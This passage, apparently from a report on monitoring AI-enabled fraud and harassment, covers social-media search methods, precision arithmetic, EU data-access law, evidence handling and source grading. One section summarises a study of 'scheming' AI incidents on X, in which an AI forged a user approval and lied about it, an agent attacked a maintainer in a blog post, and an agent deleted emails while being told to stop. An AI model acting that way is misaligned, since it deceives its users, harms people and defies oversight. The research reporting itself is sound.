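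The collection also included many cases in which people were only showing that misuse was possible. Most of the reported attacks on AI systems themselves, such as tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, were demonstrations by researchers. Searches for fraud have a similar problem, because banks and security companies use the word "deepfake" in their warnings far more often than fraudsters use it in their advertisements.

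Marchal and colleagues found that most misuse required little technical skill, and that the most common tactics involved imitating real people or faking evidence. They acknowledged that their data may be missing covert operations and less noticeable harms. Their social listening tool was proprietary, so outsiders can repeat only the manual part of the search.

### Searching X for scheming AI systems

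Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched X directly to avoid the delays and selectivity of news reports. They were looking for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend. In one case, Claude wrote itself a fake message approving the release of a website, acted on it, and then claimed the user had sent it.

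The researchers concentrated on transcripts, meaning records of an exchange with an AI system. Some were links that let anyone read a conversation on the chatbot company's own site. Others were screenshots, which are easier to fake but can also show what an AI agent did outside a chat window, such as deleting files. The search had this structure:

*AI term* AND (*scheming term* OR *reaction term*) AND (*image* OR *chatbot link*)

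The AI terms included model and company names, and the scheming terms described deception or disobedience. The researchers also included reaction terms, which expressed shock, surprise or fear, because a user whose files have just vanished may not describe the problem in technical language. They expected the reaction terms to bring in a lot of irrelevant material, which they planned to remove in the next stage.

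| Stage | Method | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Collect matching posts from X, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screen | A cheap language model discards posts with little sign of scheming | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 reads each post and its images; posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 stay | 895 posts |
| Deduplication | Merge posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

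The first language model was prompted to treat including a borderline post as far better than missing a relevant one, while the second, Claude Opus 4.6, was prompted to be conservative and choose the lower score when in doubt.

A post scored 0 if it was irrelevant, 1 if it described an ordinary error, and 2 if it made a claim without evidence. Posts with some evidence but a plausible innocent explanation scored 3 or 4. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot that made scheming or something close to it more likely than a mundane explanation, although the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. A post scoring 7 had to be strong enough to concern a sceptical expert.

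Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Raising the threshold by one point would have cut the total to 182, so the total depends heavily on how the model judged borderline posts. The incident that scored 8 involved an AI agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

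### Merging reports of the same event

In the first of three deduplication steps, software compared the wording of the posts' summaries, giving more weight to distinctive words. It grouped posts whose summaries had an average similarity of at least 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. This sorted 895 posts into 809 groups.

The software then merged groups whose posts named the same AI product and the same kind of action, such as Claude and deleting data. The posts had to fall within 60 days of each other and have an average similarity of at least 0.15. This step brought together posts that described one event in very different words, and it left 690 groups.

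Finally, the researchers checked every group of three or more posts. One contained six posts about Claude deleting data, each from a different user and about a separate event. The researchers split that group and one other, merged two more, and ended up with 698 incidents. They call this step a manual review, but their software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

The largest group contained 112 posts, published over 17 days, about one event. An agent built with the free software OpenClaw deleted or archived emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, while she told it to stop. Atherton lists the same incident, dated 23 February 2026, among those he and his colleagues added between May and July. Someone monitoring X could have known about it at least two months before they added it.

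### How well the screening worked

To test the scoring, two experts applied the same 0 to 9 scale to 52 posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so scoring a post 7 when the other rater gave it 5 counts four times as much as scoring it 6. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The two experts' agreement was 0.70. The researchers then ran nine language models on the same posts three times each and compared their scores with the experts' consensus. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the consensus, at 0.77, and its scores were also the most consistent between runs.

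This does not quite show that Claude was better than a human expert. The 0.70 compares one expert with the other, while the 0.77 compares the model with a consensus based mostly on the two experts' average, which reduces the effect of each person's quirks. The researchers also chose the best of nine models on the same 52 posts used to score it, so some of its lead may be luck.

More importantly, nobody can work out precision or recall from these figures. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each type of behaviour, so real cases were presumably much more common in the test than on X. They would have had to check a random sample of the 895 posts that passed to measure precision, and also a sample of the posts the models rejected to measure recall.

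That second check would be laborious. The first screen discarded about 3.2 million posts. If one in 10,000 of these described a real case, the screen missed about 320, more than a third of the number that eventually passed. Somebody would have to read tens of thousands of rejected posts to find even a few of those 320. The check would also miss people who described an incident in words that the search didn't include, or who posted on Reddit instead.

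The method found incidents that news-based collection had mostly missed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases. The monthly number of cases rose 4.9-fold, from 65 at the start of the study to 319 at the end, while the number of posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold.

The Centre has continued to count incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. According to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July, and 338 in the 30 days to 7 August. By 9 August it had identified 1,664 in all. The rate in June was about five a day, half the March peak of 10.5, and it rose to 11.3 in the 30 days to 7 August. Whatever caused these swings, a monitor could use them to decide when to look more closely.

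### What transfers to fraud and harassment

The Centre's method relies on witnesses who want to share their transcripts. An angry programmer whose coding assistant has wiped his hard drive may want to warn other programmers or ask whether they have seen the same thing. Fraudsters have no such motive, and their victims usually have no transcript to share.

The filters would also discard any evidence of misuse that the search collected. The first screen put posts that "could be misuse rather than misalignment" in the medium category, but only posts that fitted the description of the high category went forward. The scoring prompt then gave deliberate misuse a 0, unless the AI system had gone beyond what the user engineered, and the scale gave user-driven misuse a 1. Promotional posts and scams normally scored 0. These rules make sense for finding scheming. But a Telegram post offering voice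 clones to romance fraudsters is promotional, concerns a scam and describes deliberate misuse, and the Centre's prompt would reject it on any of these grounds.

Deduplication would need to change too. Victims seldom know which AI product a fraudster used, so software cannot merge their reports by product. Fraudsters also reuse scripts, which makes reports of separate crimes sound alike. Atherton's roundup includes a second Florida family who received an AI-generated image of their missing dog, Archer, and a demand for a vet's fee. The two cases happened nearly three months apart in different cities, but the Centre's first deduplication step could easily merge them because it compares only wording and has no time limit. A phone number, website or payment address would be a better basis for linking reports.

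Some victims do have a transcript to post, such as the men who talked to Date Bait's chatbot. Some offenders also type their prompts in public. X users reportedly asked Grok, in posts, to "unredact" photographs of women and children from the Epstein files, which Atherton's roundup lists as an incident. A search for transcripts could work well in such cases if its filters accepted cases of misuse.

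A fraud monitor can still use the general design, which is to collect broadly, discard obvious rubbish with a cheap model, score the rest with a better one, merge duplicates and test the result against human judgement. But it needs different search terms and rejection criteria, and a new set of test posts.

### A search for victims and offenders

Victims and offenders write about misuse so differently that a monitor would do better to run a separate search for each. The table sketches how these searches might differ from the Centre's.

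| | Scheming search | Victim search | Offender search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who posts** | A user who saw an AI system misbehave | The victim, a relative or a friend | A seller of tools, scripts or lessons |
| **Main terms** | AI term, plus scheming or reaction | Harm ("scammed", "sent money", "fake nudes"), plus medium ("voice", "video call", "photo") | Tool ("face swap", "voice clone"), plus sale ("price", "package", "class") |
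| **AI term** | Required | Optional, but raises priority | Usually part of the tool's description |
| **Image or link** | Required | Optional | Optional |
| **Typical false alarm** | Joke or ordinary software error | Bank's warning or shared news story | Legitimate video software |
| **Basis for merging** | AI product and action | Phone number, website, account or person imitated | Seller's account, payment address or repeated advertisement |

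The victim search should not require an AI term, because many victims will not use one. A victim might write, "They had my daughter screaming on the phone, I sent $3,000, she was at work the whole time." This may well describe a cloned voice, but the Centre's search would miss it because the post has no AI term and no image. A search without the AI requirement will also return a great many ordinary frauds, however, and someone then has to establish which of them involved AI. That can be much harder than finding the posts.

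Searches for harassment need their own search terms. A victim of fabricated intimate imagery may never use the word "deepfake", and a parent might write only that boys at school have been passing round a fake picture of her daughter. Victims may also avoid posting because publicity can lead strangers to the image, so a public search is likely to find parents, campaigners and people asking for advice for a friend more often than victims.

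Searches can also miss incidents because of language. The Date Bait advertisements targeted Indonesian men, who would probably complain in Indonesian, and a list of keywords translated from English may not include the words they would use. The Kosovo search turned up so much because Atherton went to the local press. Monitoring social media would similarly require someone who knows how people in a country talk about being cheated.

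### Offenders' channels on Telegram

Some offenders are easy to find because they want customers. *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* (Open Measures, October 2026) gives an example. "Yahoo Boys" are networks of West African fraudsters, often young men in Nigeria, best known for romance and impersonation scams.

Open Measures, a company that makes tools for tracking harmful content online, searched its Telegram data for channels and groups with "yahoo" in their names and examined their posts from 2026. Most of the relevant posts came from a handful of channels, including four one-way broadcast channels that accounted for 6,629 posts. That figure counts everything in those channels that matched the search, so it does not measure how often people talked about AI.

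Some posts discussed generative AI models and software for swapping faces and cloning voices. Some group leaders also offered "VIP classes" and "AI tools packages" to subscribers who wanted to get better at fraud.

Choosing channels by name should keep false alarms low, since few legitimate businesses would use the name Yahoo Boys. But it limits the study to fraudsters who openly identify themselves. One of the four channels no longer had "yahoo" in its name. The researchers suspected that it once had, and included it after its posts confirmed the connection. Other channels may have changed their names unnoticed. The search would also have missed 007TG, because its advertisements looked innocent. Open Measures describes its findings as a partial view of Yahoo Boys' activity on Telegram.

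A post selling lessons in face-swapping is good evidence that someone thinks fraudsters will pay for them. It does not identify a victim or show that any student used the technique, and a seller who profits from deception may well exaggerate what the package can do. For monitoring incidents, the most valuable part of these channels may be their vocabulary, because investigators can use the tool names, slang and recurring phrases to search for advertisements and victims.

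### Searching ad libraries

A monitor can search an ad library for fraudulent advertisements before any victim complains, but it needs suitable search terms. A sensible start would be the names of people whom fraudsters often imitate, combined with words such as "invest" or "guaranteed". Atherton's roundup includes deepfake advertisements showing invented confrontations between Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and the politician Nigel Farage on the BBC programme *Question Time*. A search for either name could have found these advertisements if the accompanying text included that name.

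Text searches generally cover an ad's written text but not the speech in its video. A fraudster can leave the impersonated person's name out of the caption and write "You won't believe what he admitted live on air". Searches for words like "invest" also miss fraud that doesn't involve investments. The same roundup includes fake endorsements of food and clothing by the South Korean celebrity Lee Ji-hye, and deepfakes of public figures selling honey-based supplements as treatments for Alzheimer's disease.

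The first hit is therefore most useful for finding others. The monitor can check what else the advertiser has run, search for the same caption under different names and look for other advertisements that lead to the same website. OpenAI's investigators worked outwards in the same way from accounts they already knew, but here the starting point is public. The method works less well if the fraudster gives each advertisement its own wording and website, which AI has made easier.

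A monitor can also roughly measure recall by testing its search on advertisements that victims or journalists have already reported. If 40 such advertisements were in the library at the time and the search finds 12, its recall for that sample is 30 per cent. Recall for all fraudulent advertisements could be lower, because those that attract complaints may also have the most obvious wording. The result also depends on the library being complete, and both platforms and advertisers can interfere with that.

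### Why most flagged posts may be false

Even a search that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose a monitor collects 100,000 posts, of which 100 describe a real case of AI-enabled fraud. Its software flags 90 per cent of those (90 posts) and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest (1,998 posts). Only about 4 per cent of the flagged posts would then describe a real case.

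There are 100 real cases, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 2 per cent of the 99,900 irrelevant posts, which is 1,998. The monitor now has 2,088 flagged posts, of which 90 are real, so its precision is only about 4 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are real cases, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate:

precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Improving recall barely raises precision, which would still be less than 5 per cent even if the software caught every real case. Cutting false alarms or searching where real cases are more common raises it much more, as these examples show. They all assume 90 per cent recall.

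| Real cases per 1,000 posts | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged posts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 31% |
| 50 | 2% | 70% |

The last row might describe a forum where fraud victims ask for help. Using the same software there instead of on a general search of social media would raise precision from 4 to 70 per cent, but the monitor would miss victims who didn't know about the forum or chose not to post there. Open Measures made a similar trade-off when it restricted its search to channels that called themselves "yahoo".

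A second screen, like the Centre's, also helps. Suppose it too catches 90 per cent of the real cases that reach it and wrongly passes 2 per cent of the rest. It would keep 81 real posts and about 40 false ones, a precision of 67 per cent. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the false posts that the first model wrongly passed are likely to be harder than average for the second. If the second wrongly passed 20 per cent of them, about 400 false posts would remain and precision would be 17 per cent.

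The same arithmetic shows why the Centre's count needs a direct check. Fewer than one in 3,700 of the posts the Centre collected are among the 895. If the whole process wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 10,000, it would produce about 340 false reports, or 38 per cent of the 895. The actual rate could be much lower, but a test on 52 posts is far too small to detect errors that rare.

A small organisation can still use software with a precision of 4 per cent if it has time to read the flagged posts. At two minutes a post, one person could read all 2,088 in about 70 hours and pick out the 90 that looked real. The ten cases that the software missed would be among the 97,912 unflagged posts that nobody would read.

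## Legal and practical limits on collection

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience began its search for scheming AI systems with 3.4 million posts from X. In late 2026, a monitor that wanted to search that many posts for fraud would have to pay X for them, persuade X that it qualifies for free access, or copy them from the website and risk a ban. Premise 2 requires that a monitor can lawfully collect a trace as well as find it, and the trace must last long enough for someone to save it.

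### What access costs

An application programming interface (API) lets a program request thousands of posts from a platform at once. Twitter, now X, gave academics free use of its API until 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that researchers lost these tools while demand for independent evidence about platforms was growing.

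*X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) reports that X went on to sell access for $200 or $5,000 a month, and then introduced a charge for each post. A guide for software developers gives the price as $0.005 per post read, with a cap of 3 million reads per billing cycle (Czuryszkiewicz, 2026). Xpoz (2026), which sells a competing service, found the same price in October. Anyone who needs more than 3 million reads per cycle has to negotiate a contract with X.

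The Centre's 3,391,950 posts would cost about $17,000 at half a cent each, or $24 for each of the 698 incidents it identified. Nearly all of that money would go towards irrelevant posts. Paying per post encourages narrow searches, which would miss posts by the many fraud victims who don't mention AI.

Meta and TikTok offer research tools to people whose applications they approve. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) calls TikTok's tool "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". Such gaps can do more damage than high prices, because researchers know which posts they couldn't afford but may not know which ones a tool left out. Telegram is more open, and software can read its public channels for free. Studying the Yahoo Boys' sales pitches on Telegram may therefore be cheaper than studying their victims' complaints on X.

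### The right to public data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some monitors a right to free data. It provides separate routes to public and non-public data. It covers services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include Facebook, X and TikTok, but the overview by Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act* does not list Telegram among the designated companies.

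| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who qualifies** | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without an institution | Researchers at a research organisation who pass a regulator's vetting |
| **Who decides** | The platform | The regulator where the platform is based, usually Ireland's |
| **What they can request** | Material visible in the platform's interface | Internal data, such as records of reported posts |
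| **Time allowed** | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, which the regulator can extend |

Applicants for public data must also disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what they need, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Their research must contribute to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU. These include illegal content, gender-based violence and threats to consumer protection, so AI-enabled fraud and fabricated nudes both seem to qualify. A consumer group could apply, but companies such as SentinelOne and Open Measures, which have done some of the most useful work on AI-enabled abuse, may struggle to show that they are independent of commercial interests.

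X interpreted the rules narrowly. It accepted only 4.7 per cent of applications in May 2024, rejected researchers based outside the EU, and argued that research had to concern the platform's own design and systems, not what bad actors did on it. In December 2025 the Commission rejected this interpretation and fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The decision helps small monitors. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that, under the decision, X should not charge eligible researchers, require an institutional affiliation or prohibit scraping (copying public pages automatically). Researchers can start scraping without permission, but X may block them until they prove that they qualify.

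The Act does not define "publicly accessible". The legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the phrase should cover any information that platforms display to the public. That would include a deepfake video and the comments under it, but not direct messages. Platforms still disagree about where public data ends, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Even Verfassungsblog's broad definition may not help a monitor who asks for a post after the platform has deleted it, because the public can no longer see it.

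### Vetted access and enforcement

Vetted researchers can request data that the public never sees, which might include complaints about fraudulent advertisements or advertisements a platform has removed. The vetting is strict. On 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, Goanta and Iamnitchi's team requested TikTok data on the Romanian election, including posts that users had reported. Their application was rejected on 19 February 2026 for problems on five of seven points. One problem was that the documents meant to prove they were university researchers were in the wrong language.

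Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later, Bruns reported that none had succeeded. Even if regulators start approving applications, a wait of 80 working days suits a study of last year's frauds much better than a search for advertisements running this week.

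Vetted access could eventually reach AI developers too. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. In principle, researchers could then request some of OpenAI's logs. The scope of this access is unclear. OpenAI might argue that the designation covers ChatGPT's search function but not other uses, such as a scammer's request to translate a love letter, and regulators would have to protect the privacy of millions of innocent users.

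X has promised to provide free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission accepted this plan on 16 July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although the board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient because of its audit measures. Elon Musk is trying to overturn the fine with the US government's support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

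In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok were not giving researchers adequate access to public data. TikTok responded that loosening its safeguards could conflict with data protection law. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the findings against Meta were still unresolved on 30 November 2026, when the company settled a separate case about how users report illegal content. For now, a monitor's chances of getting access depend heavily on the platform. X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters, according to another post on Bruns's site, Snurblog.

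### Why evidence disappears

In early 2025, Toronto's Social Media Lab examined fraudulent Facebook and Instagram advertisements that used the faces of Canadian politicians. The lab's *The Hidden Game* describes a trick it calls "chameleon ads". A fraudster submits a harmless advertisement, perhaps for running shoes, and waits for Meta to approve it. He then swaps in a politician's picture and a link to a cryptocurrency scam. After a short run he can restore the original, so a moderator who follows up a complaint finds nothing wrong. One such advertisement had six versions, four with shoes and two with politicians. Meta's ad library had listed it as active since 14 March, but it had run for only 22 hours in total.

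When Meta catches a scam, it often deletes the advertiser's whole Facebook page, and the page's commercial advertisements then disappear from the ad library. Meta archives political advertisements, but an advertisement for a fake investment scheme usually counts as commercial, even if it features a party leader. The lab managed to preserve only its own screenshots as evidence.

Moderation can remove the public record of the frauds it stops. If Meta gets better at catching scams, a monitor that searches its ad library will find fewer of them, even if fraudsters submit just as many.

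EU law only partly solves this problem. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep a public record of every advertisement for a year after it last ran. If the platform removed the advertisement for breaking the law or its own rules, the record must give the reason for removal but omit the content and the names of the advertiser and whoever paid. A researcher could count removals for fraud but couldn't see which used a deepfake.

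A monitor should save a suspicious advertisement immediately, along with the advertiser's name, the ad library ID, the linked website and the time. It should check the advertisement again within hours in case the content has changed, for example from shoes to a prime minister.

Contracts can require a monitor to destroy evidence it has already saved. X's developer rules have long required customers to delete their copies of posts that users delete from the platform, which can help fraudsters hide evidence. Vetted researchers have more protection because platforms should not impose deletion rules on them unless the regulator has specified those rules.

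### Closed groups

Anyone can read a public Telegram channel, including a researcher who uses a pseudonym for safety. The fraudster has chosen to address the public, and the researcher has not deceived anyone to get in. A group whose invitation link is posted on a public page is a harder case. If the link admits everyone who clicks, the group resembles a website that anyone can register for. But if an administrator asks newcomers who they are, a researcher who pretends to be a retiree with savings to invest has gained access by deception.

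A researcher who uses a fake account to collect information may breach the platform's rules and, depending on the country, laws on privacy or unauthorised access. This can also weaken a later prosecution if the defence claims that the researcher encouraged the crime. Police forces usually need authorisation for undercover work, and a charity has no comparable supervision.

The ethical objection depends on who else is in the group. In the scripted WhatsApp group that OpenAI described, everyone except the targets was part of the fraud. Lying to the scammers may not seem very serious, but an undercover researcher would also be copying the targets' messages without their knowledge. The researcher would have to choose between warning the targets, which would end the investigation, and watching them lose their money. Using a false identity would be worse in a support group for victims of fabricated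 nudes, whose members are there because someone has already violated their privacy.

Investigative journalists sometimes go undercover when the public interest is strong and no other method would work, with an editor and a lawyer to approve the plan. That can be justified for a single investigation, but it is poorly suited to routine monitoring, which would mean deceiving people every week in the hope of finding something. It is better to invite group members to share what they have seen, even though this misses groups in which nobody has become suspicious.

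### What data protection law requires

A public post is still personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a monitor needs a legal basis for collecting it. A charity would often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing its purpose against the interests of the people in the data. It must collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure and delete it when the purpose ends. It must also tell people that it holds their data, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Many countries relax some of these rules for journalism and research.

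Suppose a woman posts that she sent $3,000 to someone who imitated her daughter's voice. A monitor needs the date, the amount, the method and perhaps the caller's number so it can merge duplicate reports. It doesn't need her name, and it can replace her username with a code. It should paraphrase her post in anything it publishes, because anyone could find her by searching for an exact quotation.

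The GDPR also protects suspected offenders. It restricts the handling of data about criminal offences, so a private body may need specific legal authority to keep a list of alleged fraudsters. Such a list could include innocent people, because fraudsters can make a call appear to come from a stranger's number.

The law gives extra protection to information about a person's sex life. One exception covers information that the person has "manifestly made public" themselves. That exception would not cover a fabricated nude posted by a harasser, however many people had seen it.

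### Sexual images

In the United States, possessing child sexual abuse material is a federal crime with no exemption for research. People have a narrow defence if they have fewer than three images, promptly destroy them or report them to the police, and show them to nobody else. British courts treat downloading such an image as making one. The law in both countries can also apply to realistic fakes, so a researcher who saves a fake nude that a pupil made of a classmate may be committing a serious offence, even if the researcher is keeping it as evidence.

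Police can examine this material, as can a few authorised organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. A monitor who comes across a suspected image should report its web address to one of these bodies, without taking a screenshot or sending the image to a colleague for a second opinion. If the person shown may not be an adult, the safe course is to assume that the image shows a child.

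Researchers can learn a good deal without looking at the images by surveying pupils, reading court records, studying how "nudify" apps advertise, and using the figures that hotlines publish. Software can also compare files with a list of hashes, which are short codes calculated from known abuse images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method to search LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped to confirm the matches. But hash lists contain only images that someone has already identified, so a fake that a pupil has just made will not match.

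The law on possessing sexual deepfakes of adults is usually less strict, so monitors have more discretion over whether to keep a copy. The victim may need one to convince the police or to show her employer that the image is fake, and the original may soon be gone. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the victim. But a victim who makes that request wants fewer copies to exist. A monitor that keeps one adds to the number of people who have seen the image, and may expose her again if someone steals or leaks its files.

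A monitor seldom needs to store fake nudes to count cases. It can record the web address, account, date, caption and number of views, and keep a hash to recognise the same file elsewhere. Without the image, nobody can later check it for signs of AI, but that matters little for a count and doesn't justify storing fake nudes of hundreds of women. The image may matter much more in an individual case, and the victim should decide whether the monitor keeps a copy. If she wants it to, the monitor should encrypt the file, limit access to named staff and agree a deletion date with her.

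## Verifying a report: from first signal to graded finding

A monitor that has found and lawfully saved a suspicious post still doesn't know whether it is true. Premise 3 requires the report to be genuine, but people who post about fraud may be lying, mistaken or repeating what a neighbour told them. Intelligence analysts have long had the same problem with informants, so they grade each report twice.

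### Separate grades for source and information

NATO's grading system, which many analysts call the Admiralty Code, combines a letter for the source's reliability with a number for the information's credibility. The table below paraphrases the scales in the UK Ministry of Defence's intelligence manual, *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2023).

| Letter | How far to trust the source | Number | How far to believe the claim |
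|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entirely | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
| B | In most cases | 2 | Likely to be true |
| C | To a fair degree | 3 | Could be true |
| D | Only occasionally | 4 | Open to doubt |
| E | Not at all | 5 | Unlikely to be true |
| F | Not enough known to say | 6 | Not enough known to say |

The letter depends largely on how accurate the source's earlier reports were, although analysts also consider motive, expertise and access. The number depends on whether the claim itself is plausible and whether other evidence supports it. An improbable report from a usually reliable source gets B5, while an unreliable source's report gets E1 if other sources have confirmed it.

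F6 means that the analyst has no basis for a judgement yet, not that the report ranks lowest. Most posts by strangers start there. The letter may never improve, because the US Army criteria reproduced in Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* require even a C source to have provided valid information in the past. Someone posting about fraud for the first time has no such record, however honest she is.

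Analysts grade the source and the claim separately because a reliable source can pass on a false claim. The Ministry of Defence notes that the source may be sincerely mistaken or under hostile control. A source may also be repeating something it has no way of knowing, so the College of Policing, which issues guidance to British police, tells staff to establish how the source got the information.

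Even a respectable publication can introduce an error when it retells someone else's findings. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience analysed "over 18,000 transcripts" in its search for scheming AI systems. The Centre's own figure was 183,420, so somebody probably dropped a digit. An analyst could reasonably grade the magazine B for reliability and its figure 5 for credibility.

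### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when several reports repeat a claim from one source and readers mistake the repetition for confirmation. This happened to the Centre's findings twice in 2026.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), a 27 March entry in its incident monitor, lists 15 articles about the Centre's study of posts on X. Seven are in Greek, and two of those have the same headline. The OECD's software filed the study, with its nearly 700 cases, as a single incident. It also labelled each article separately, classifying 14 as describing an incident and one, from The Cool Down, as describing only a hazard because no direct harm had been reported. Since all 15 articles covered the same study, the difference in labels must have come from how each journalist wrote it up or how the software processed the articles.

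Milli Chronicle (2026) reported that the Centre had shared its study of misbehaving chatbots with the *Guardian*, and much of the coverage may be based on that newspaper's story. An analyst who counted articles could therefore wrongly conclude that 15 newsrooms had investigated the subject. The columnist Bordoloi complained on the Indian website Sify that almost everyone had picked up the study without thinking hard about its number or its method.

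The pattern recurred on 29 August, when The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) attributed a July count of more than 300 incidents to findings shared with the *Guardian*. About half an hour later, the same Pakistani newspaper published a second article on the count, *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The OECD's single entry for the count has an AI-written explanation that mentions "injury to persons via cyberattacks", but the entry lists only public interest and psychological harm. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page also repeated the count as a briefing point, though nothing suggests the air force had examined the posts behind it.

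Both OECD entries record another monitor's research findings as an incident. A researcher who pooled the catalogues could therefore count the same event three times. For example, an AI agent's deletion of emails from Summer Yue's inbox appears among the Centre's 698 incidents, in the AI Incident Database, and within the OECD's March entry.

An entry in an incident database does not confirm a claim. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm. At the time, the database held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. That ratio measures how much coverage the incidents received, and some reports may well have copied others.

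A report that merely copies another adds no evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a newspaper is four times as likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. One report raises the probability that it is true to 80 per cent. Three newspapers that investigated separately would raise it to about 98 per cent, because the odds multiply (4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1). If the second and third merely copied the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent.

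To find out which has happened, an analyst traces each article back to the sources it cites and looks for shared quotations, figures and mistakes. Shared mistakes are especially useful. If another article also gives the number of transcripts as 18,000, it probably shares a source with the magazine's, since two journalists are unlikely to drop the same digit independently.

### An invented case, from post to finding

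Suppose a man called Dan posts this in a public Facebook group for Harnwick, an imaginary English town, at 6.40 on a Tuesday evening: "Scammers are ringing people with an AI clone of Cllr Helen Pryce's voice, asking for £180 for garden waste. DON'T PAY."

An analyst working for a monitor would save the post, find its earliest version, identify the witness, check the place and time, and look for an independent second source. She would then list rival explanations, grade the report, decide whether to alert anyone, and log what would change the finding.

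She saves the post first because Dan could delete it within the hour. The Berkeley Protocol, from OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, lists the minimum for evidence in court as the web address, the page's source code, and a full-page capture with the date and time. It also recommends saving any attached files, the surrounding comments, available metadata (such as the upload time), and a record of who collected the material and how.

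The analyst then calculates a hash of each file. If anyone alters the file later, its hash will no longer match. Checking the hash can therefore reveal tampering after collection, but it cannot show whether Dan told the truth.

The Protocol also calls for an untouched evidentiary copy, with separate working copies for analysis. A chain of custody records everyone who has held the material, when they had it and what they did with it. For backup, the Protocol cites experts' advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. The analyst knows nothing about Dan and has nothing to compare with his post, so she grades it F6.

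Next she searches for distinctive phrases from the post and finds a longer version in a local gardening group. A woman called Moira posted it at 1.05 that afternoon, and Dan copied several of her sentences. Moira wrote that the caller "sounded exactly like Helen Pryce". She did not mention AI; Dan seems to have added that.

The analyst therefore has two claims to grade: that callers posing as Pryce asked for money, and that they used a cloned voice. The two posts count as one source for the first claim, and Moira's post is still graded F6. Her version may not be the original either, because the story could have started in a private chat, which is why the Protocol recommends the phrase "first copy found online".

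Moira explains in a public reply to a neighbour that her father took the call and that he has known Pryce for years. She adds a photograph of his phone's display, which shows a call at 2.12 on Monday afternoon. Her account is nine years old and full of posts about Harnwick school fairs and missing cats, so she probably lives there. But she has no track record of reporting fraud, so her letter remains F. Her story is specific, she heard it from her father, and she posted it within a day of the call, so the analyst moves the report to F3.

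The place and time also fit. The council's website shows garden-waste charges were due that week. Its video archive shows Pryce chairing a planning meeting from 2.00 to 3.30 on Monday, so she could not have made a live call at 2.12. A hoaxer could have looked up the same facts. The analyst decides they are enough for F2, though a stricter colleague might have left the grade at F3.

On Tuesday night, the local newspaper publishes "AI clone of councillor targets pensioners". The article gets B2 on the claim that the calls took place. Its letter is better than that of Moira's post because the newspaper is usually reliable, but its number is the same because the article quotes only Dan's post and adds no new evidence.

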